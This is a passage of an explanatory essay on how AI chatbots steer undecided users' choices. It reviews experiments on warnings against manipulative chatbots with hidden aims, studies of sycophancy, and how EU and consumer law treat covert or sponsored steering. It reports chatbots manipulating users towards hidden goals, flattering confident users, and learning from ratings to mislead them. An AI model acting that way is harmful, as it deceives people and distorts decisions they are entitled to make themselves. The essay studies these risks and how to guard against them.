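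These results need not conflict with the failed warnings about autocomplete. A person reading a chatbot's case for a policy can see that it is an argument and think of objections. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who knew the chatbot's aim reported doing this more. Someone who accepts a suggested ending to a sentence has less reason to object. No experiment has given the same warning in both settings, so this explanation is untested.

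*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the hiker's situation. The researchers asked 488 Americans how far they believed eight statements and how confident they were, then had each person choose from the topics where both ratings were lowest. Participants sought advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim, such as getting them to take financial risks. For about half of them, an interface called DISARM interrupted after the third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then tagged each manipulative reply and, if the person clicked, showed the tactic and the aim behind it. People moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim with DISARM, compared with 15.3 points without it.

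Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs, although the DISARM group's beliefs had hardly changed. DISARM kept people from adopting a bad view but did not necessarily help them form a good one. It would also be hard to use in practice, because it relied on a plan that the chatbot recorded before each reply. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model agreed with them little more than chance would predict.

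Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, used software that reads only the conversation. Their 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them. Alerts at the moment of steering lowered the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Neither briefing people beforehand nor using alerts that required a written response significantly reduced that share. With only about 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from either.

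The averaging model gives a reason to expect warnings to help less when a person has little other information. Suppose two hikers both rate light boots at 50, and a chatbot suggests 70. A warning makes both hikers treat the suggestion as less precise, raising the SD they assign to it from 10 to 40.

| SD of the hiker's own view | Her rating without a warning | Her rating after a warning |
|---|---|---|
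| 20 | 66 | 54 |
| 60 | 69 | 64 |

The warning removes three quarters of the first hiker's movement but less than a third of the second's. The DISARM result is more encouraging, but the researchers did not test confident people for comparison. The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues fits the arithmetic better. Many of its readers seem to have had no favourite, and a warning and "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect.

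### Design choices

The evidence favours keeping sponsors from influencing a chatbot's wording over labelling sponsored suggestions, because most of the effect in the book experiment came from instructing the chatbot to persuade. A company that separates advertisements from answers, as OpenAI says it does, removes this more powerful method and protects undecided shoppers without requiring them to notice anything.

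She could also write down which way she is leaning before she asks the AI. Poonsiriwong and colleagues review research showing that, in tasks with a single decision, people relied less on an AI's wrong answers if they had to pause or commit to a judgment before seeing its recommendation. But these methods failed in a study of judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

When someone has no preference yet, an early leaning can be arbitrary and still stick, as the first prices did in the anchoring experiments. A chatbot that begins by asking "Light or heavy?" could create the preference it was supposed to protect. Leanings are not always fixed, since many people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment moved away from the one they had stated. But everyone in the experiment stated a leaning, so the effect of stating one is unknown. The hiker would probably do better to write down what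 she does know, such as her route, her budget and last year's ankle sprain. Researchers have not tested this approach.

A user who tells a chatbot which option she favours also risks having it simply agree with her. The AI Security Institute found that models agree more with users who sound more certain. Having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. It is therefore safer to ask "Are light boots suitable for a week in the hills?" than to say "I'm sure I want light boots". The experiment measured the models' replies and did not test whether people made better choices.

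A chatbot's questions don't necessarily protect people from its influence, since the assistant in Li's simulation steered shoppers by choosing what to ask. Prompting people to reflect has produced mixed results. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested 3,793 British and American adults on scenarios designed to trigger common errors. One group had to consult a chatbot that gave advice, and another a chatbot that encouraged reflection and gave no answers.

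In one scenario, people had booked a hotel room for a meeting before a better room became available at no charge. Without AI, those who had paid a large fee were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel than those who had paid a small deposit. Direct advice cut this gap to 16 points, while the reflective chatbot had no significant effect. Direct advice also nearly eliminated the effect of a random number on estimates of daily births in the United States. However, that question has a correct answer the chatbot could supply, unlike the question of what boots are worth to a particular hiker.

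The scenario closest to hers was a choice of magazine subscriptions. Some people saw an extra option that cost the same as the most expensive subscription but was plainly worse. This decoy made the expensive subscription more popular among people who got direct advice from AI, but not among those without AI. In the team's own trials, the chatbot sometimes explained the trick correctly and then recommended the subscription that the trick was meant to sell. About 30% of people assigned to direct advice and 35% of those assigned to reflection dropped out, compared with 6% of those without AI, so all these comparisons are less reliable than one would expect from the sample size.

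Three other measures seem sensible, but nobody has tested whether they protect undecided people from an AI's influence:

- Explaining features helped shoppers state preferences in the study by Saracay and colleagues. It may also make them harder to steer, provided the explanations include disadvantages.
- Showing several options in random order would stop one pair from always coming first. It would not stop a chatbot from describing that pair more warmly.
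- Delaying the decision gives an effect time to fade. Some effects fade quickly, but at the rate measured in the social media pilot, waiting overnight would remove less than 3% of the effect. The hiker may gain more by using the time to ask a friend.

### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI. Two of the bans, in Article 5(1)(a) and (b), concern manipulation and have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks either can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To prove a breach of Article 5(1)(a), a regulator has to establish all five of its elements.

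| Element | What a regulator must show | If a chatbot steers a hiker to light boots |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | A hidden payment might count, but an accidental slant probably would not |
| Distortion | Its objective or effect was to materially distort behaviour | Either is enough |
| Impaired judgment | It appreciably reduced someone's ability to make an informed decision | Leaving out ankle support might do this |
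| Changed decision | The person took a decision she "would not have otherwise taken" | Hard to say if she was undecided |
| Harm | It caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Very unlikely for one pair of boots |

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act's ban on manipulation applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. It could therefore cover a chatbot that learned from customers' ratings to mislead them. Under guidelines the European Commission published in February 2025, the ban does not cover lawful persuasion. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that these guidelines are not binding.

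The fourth element has the same weakness as asking whether the hiker would have wanted something else, because an undecided person may have had no single decision to be diverted from. Evidence about groups can avoid this problem, since the article also covers distortion of the behaviour of "a group of persons". A regulator could compare the choices of people who used the paid version of a chatbot with those of people who used the unpaid version, as Werner and colleagues did with shoppers whose assistants favoured different products.

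The Act's harm requirement excludes most shopping. A regulator would have a better case if a chatbot manipulated someone into a ruinous loan. The recitals also mention harm that accumulates over time.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It does not require a manipulative technique or a changed decision. The vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, a list that the European Platform for Rehabilitation also sets out, so being undecided does not qualify by itself. A poor person who is unsure whether to borrow could be protected because she is poor, but a well-paid person could not be protected just for being unsure.

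Amendments in 2026 left these two bans unchanged. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) describes two new prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, they concern apps that create fake nude images and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reported no formal enforcement of Article 5 by April 2026, so it is still unclear how strictly regulators will interpret each element.

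Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI. A similar label made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They suggest that the EU's political advertising rules, which require advertisers to name the sponsor, would be a better model for persuasive chatbots.

### Undisclosed sponsorship

Consumer law fits the paid boot recommendation better because it does not require significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from hiding the commercial purpose of a message if this is likely to change the average consumer's decision. It bans some practices outright, including search results that do not clearly disclose payment for a higher ranking. Because the general test concerns the average consumer, a court does not have to establish what one undecided hiker would have bought. The directive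 also gives extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of their credulity, a category closer to a trusting first-time buyer than any in Article 5(1)(b).

A payment that changes only the questions a chatbot asks is harder to classify. In Li's simulation, the system that chose the product did not know which one had a sponsor, so nobody had paid for a higher ranking in the ordinary sense. Zac and Gal point out that consumer law has traditionally focused on false claims, omissions and identifiable advertisements, while chatbots can influence people through which products they show and how they describe them. The United States has a similar gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising and expects endorsers to disclose payments, but these rules are easiest to apply to recognisable endorsements.

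The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law to address manipulative design and related practices. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act does not yet bind any company.

### The case against stricter rules

Stricter rules could deprive people of useful advice. People who talked to the ordinary chatbot in the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann made smaller errors, and direct advice reduced several common mistakes in the Behavioural Insights Team's study. A company facing a vague ban and large fines might have its chatbot list fifteen features of boots and recommend nothing. That would be least useful to a hiker who doesn't know which features matter. It might not prevent influence either, since chatbots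 that recommended nothing in the study by Rahman and colleagues still shifted people's values.

Warnings can also weaken persuasion that benefits people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing the chatbot's aim made people think worse of the campaign behind it, and they expect a similar reaction to public bodies that use chatbots openly. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI after their warning, but they did not test whether the warning also made people resist accurate advice.

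These objections are stronger against broad bans on influence than against rules on payment. Zac and Gal argue that lawmakers should consider requiring AI intermediaries to act in users' interests, much as a trustee must. Such a duty is hard to define for a hiker who has no view about boot weight, because someone would have to decide what her interests are. A narrower duty would avoid that problem by requiring only that undisclosed payments not affect what the chatbot asks, mentions or recommends. The chatbot could still recommend a particular pair of boots.
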